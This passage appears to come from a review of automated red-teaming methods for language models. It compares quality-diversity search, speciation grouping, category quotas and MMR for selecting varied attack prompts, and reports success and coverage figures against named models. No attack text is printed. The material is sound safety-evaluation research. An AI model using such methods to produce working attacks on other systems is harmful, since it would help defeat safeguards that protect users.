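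Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained several attack models and made each responsible for some of the attack styles. They argue that distances between embeddings may miss real differences in style and harm, so they rewarded an attacker for producing a harmful response in the particular cell it was told to fill. The table shows the share of cells filled for three targets:

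| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example attacks, no cell named | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Trained on example attacks, cell named | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Earlier method that rewards varied prompts | 81% | 75% | 79% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% | 99% | 97% |

Naming the cell raised the share by 9 to 15 points with no further training. That was enough to overtake the earlier method by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) on two of the three targets.

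Any prompt of the right kind fills a cell, whether or not the attack succeeds, so Wang and colleagues also add up the harmfulness scores of all the stored prompts. Their method had the highest total on every target. Dividing each total by the share of cells filled shows that, on Llama and Gemma, the average score per filled cell was slightly lower than with the earlier method, so the whole improvement came from filling more cells. On Qwen, the average was about 8% higher too. The comparison favours their method in one respect, since the same grid defined both its reward and the measure.

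*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that passes a minimum harmfulness score instead of only the best in each cell. The attack model writes a batch of candidates for a cell, and a filter removes those that share too much wording before any are run on the target. This combines a quota with a redundancy check, though the check is a cut-off and not a penalty. On one set of starting prompts, the best stored prompt per cell succeeded 95.6% of the time against a Ministral model, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming.

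RainbowPlus also produced an average of 10,418 distinct prompts against that model, while Rainbow Teaming produced 100. Rainbow Teaming stored one prompt per cell, so RainbowPlus, with a similar grid, stored about a hundred per cell. Both methods had about the same diversity of wording. The extra prompts would help a developer study or repair a known weakness, but they add no categories.

The choice of categories can leave a grid with cells that no prompt could fill. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorted attacks by strategy, encoding and length into a grid of 216 cells, and filled 36. An empty cell shows only that the search stored no prompt there. Every prompt carried the same placeholder request, so length may have depended largely on strategy and encoding, making many cells impossible to fill.

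The grid did show differences between targets. Two of the six strategies worked on GPT-4o-mini and two on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only one worked on both, and none worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A quota based on one target's weak cells would therefore have suited another poorly. The results are rough because the judge looked mainly for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of the 50 responses that Mitra checked.

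### Groups without preset categories

Testers can also let the groups form during the search. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar and Desell (2026) make the most successful prompt in each group its leader. A new prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the leader. Otherwise it goes into a reserve, from which new groups can form. The distance measure gives a 70% weight to the difference between the prompts' embeddings and a 30% weight to the difference in how a classifier rated the target's responses. A group holds at most 25 prompts, and the search stops building on a group that has not improved for seven generations.

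Each of five runs formed between 12 and 28 groups. The highest toxicity score was 0.73, compared with 0.47 for the same search without groups, and the prompts covered more topics. Scores improved only at the top of the range. The 95th percentile was 0.30 with groups and 0.31 without.

This approach avoids the list of categories but again depends on the similarity measure. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tests how much the measure matters by sorting the same 3,139 prompts using either embeddings or a model that judges whether one text implies another. It also compares two grouping rules. One puts a prompt with a nearby leader. The other links neighbours in chains, so two very different prompts can end up together if enough intermediate ones connect them.

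| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Groups | Grouped prompts in the largest group | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Nearby leader | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings | Chains | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Implication | Nearby leader | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Implication | Chains | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

A tester who counted each group as one failure mode could have reported anywhere from 10 to 463 failure modes for the same set of prompts.

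Shelar and Desell then ran full searches of 2,000 prompts, ten times for each combination. With chains, searches using either similarity measure reached a median score of 0.80 for the 50 best prompts, compared with 0.60 for a search without groups. Among prompts scoring above 0.9, however, the embedding version had 21 groups covering 20 topics, while the implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts covering seven topics. Almost half of those 70 prompts came from a single starting prompt. The differences in score between grouping rules could be due to chance. The variety of the best prompts fell during the search under every combination.

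### Failures nobody named

A quota's main weakness is that it reserves no places for kinds of failure missing from its list. Wei and colleagues say that requiring hits in all six of their threat categories prevents systematic blind spots, but it can prevent only those within the six. The requirement is also impossible to meet if the target resists every attack in one category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low. It also warns that the instructions given to a red team can change which risks it covers, and a list of categories is one such instruction.

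MMR needs no list of failure types, so it can pick an unfamiliar prompt that no category would have included. But it can't separate prompts by a distinction that its similarity measure ignores. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) addresses this problem in document search, where five passages can differ in content but all take the same side of a dispute. It compares MMR at λ = 0.5 with a quota for each side. Both methods start with the 20 most relevant documents, but the quota method looks as far as the 50th if the first 20 don't fill one side's quota. A red team could likewise search beyond its shortlist when a reserved place would otherwise stay empty.

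Labels are sometimes wrong, as the AutoPI experiment showed, so some of a category's places may go to prompts that belong in another. Fine categories also use up the query budget quickly. Trying each cell of a 216-cell grid just once takes 216 queries.

### Using quotas and MMR together

A tester can split a fixed number of places between the two methods. The tester first fills one place for each named category with its most relevant prompt, then uses MMR to fill the remaining places from the whole pool, including prompts that fit no category. The reserved prompts count as already picked, so MMR penalises anything close to them. This follows the order of Zhang and colleagues' combined selection, but uses MMR instead of ranking by success.

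The six-prompt example shows the effect. Suppose the tester's list has two categories, one containing families A and B and the other containing family C, while d1 fits neither. The budget is still three. The reserved places go to a1 and c1, and MMR chooses the third prompt. As before, the first target fails on families A, B and C, and the second on C and D:

| λ | MMR alone | Failures found, first and second target | Quota, then MMR | Failures found, first and second target |
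|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | a1, a2, a3 | 1 and 0 | a1, c1, a2 | 2 and 1 |
| 0.7 | a1, b1, a2 | 2 and 0 | a1, c1, b1 | 3 and 1 |
| 0.5 | a1, b1, c1 | 3 and 1 | a1, c1, b1 | 3 and 1 |
| 0.3 | a1, d1, c1 | 2 and 2 | a1, c1, d1 | 2 and 2 |

The quota helps most when the weight is too high, because it guarantees c1 a place. It makes no difference at weights of 0.5 or 0.3, where MMR picks c1 anyway. A quota alone could not have picked d1, because d1 would not belong to any category.

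Poor categories make the combination worse than MMR alone. Suppose the list puts a1 and a2 in separate categories because they apply the same attack to different subjects. Both reserved places then go to family A. At λ = 0.5 the third place goes to b1, and the tester finds two failures on the first target and none on the second.

With a larger budget, the tester can also use MMR inside each category, so that ten reserved places don't go to ten rewordings of the same prompt. How many places to reserve depends on how much the tester trusts the list. Zhang and colleagues reserved 200 of 500 places, but every prompt in their pool had a known goal. A team testing a new kind of system, with little idea of how it might fail, has reason to reserve fewer.

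### The direct evidence on MMR

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested MMR against similarity ranking on red-team prompts. The closest use of MMR is in *Automatic Generation of Behavioral Test Cases For Natural Language Processing* (2024), which groups texts by topic and uses MMR to choose varied examples of each topic for building tests, so that "Five stars" and "Five stars!!!" don't both represent the same topic. The examples are ordinary texts rather than attacks. MMR is one step of a larger method, and the paper does not compare it with similarity ranking.

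*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* also selects attacks under a limit on attempts, but it studies past success, the meaning of the request and feedback from earlier attempts rather than overlap between attacks.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, select responses for quality and diversity. They keep the prompt fixed, have the target model begin many responses, and continue only those that look promising and differ from one another. The method matched the success rate of large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the compute. When only a few responses were allowed, it did 26% to 40% better than two other sampling methods and exposed more kinds of failure.

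The variety also helped in repairing the target. After safety training on the failures this method found, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% and 41% after training on failures from the other two methods. The study supports choosing for both quality and variety. It can't show whether similarity between prompts predicts which failures they cause, because the method compares the beginnings of the target's responses rather than the prompts.

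A direct trial would need only modest resources. Zhang and colleagues' design already has a shared pool, a fixed budget and ten separate targets, so only the two selection rules, MMR and similarity ranking, would need to be added. Running 500 prompts chosen by each rule on ten models would take 10,000 queries for each weight tested, or fewer if the selections overlap. The known attacks would have to come from outside the pool, because otherwise a successful prompt would be its own closest match, with a similarity of 1. The successful prompts would also need to be labelled by cause, as in the fair comparison described earlier.
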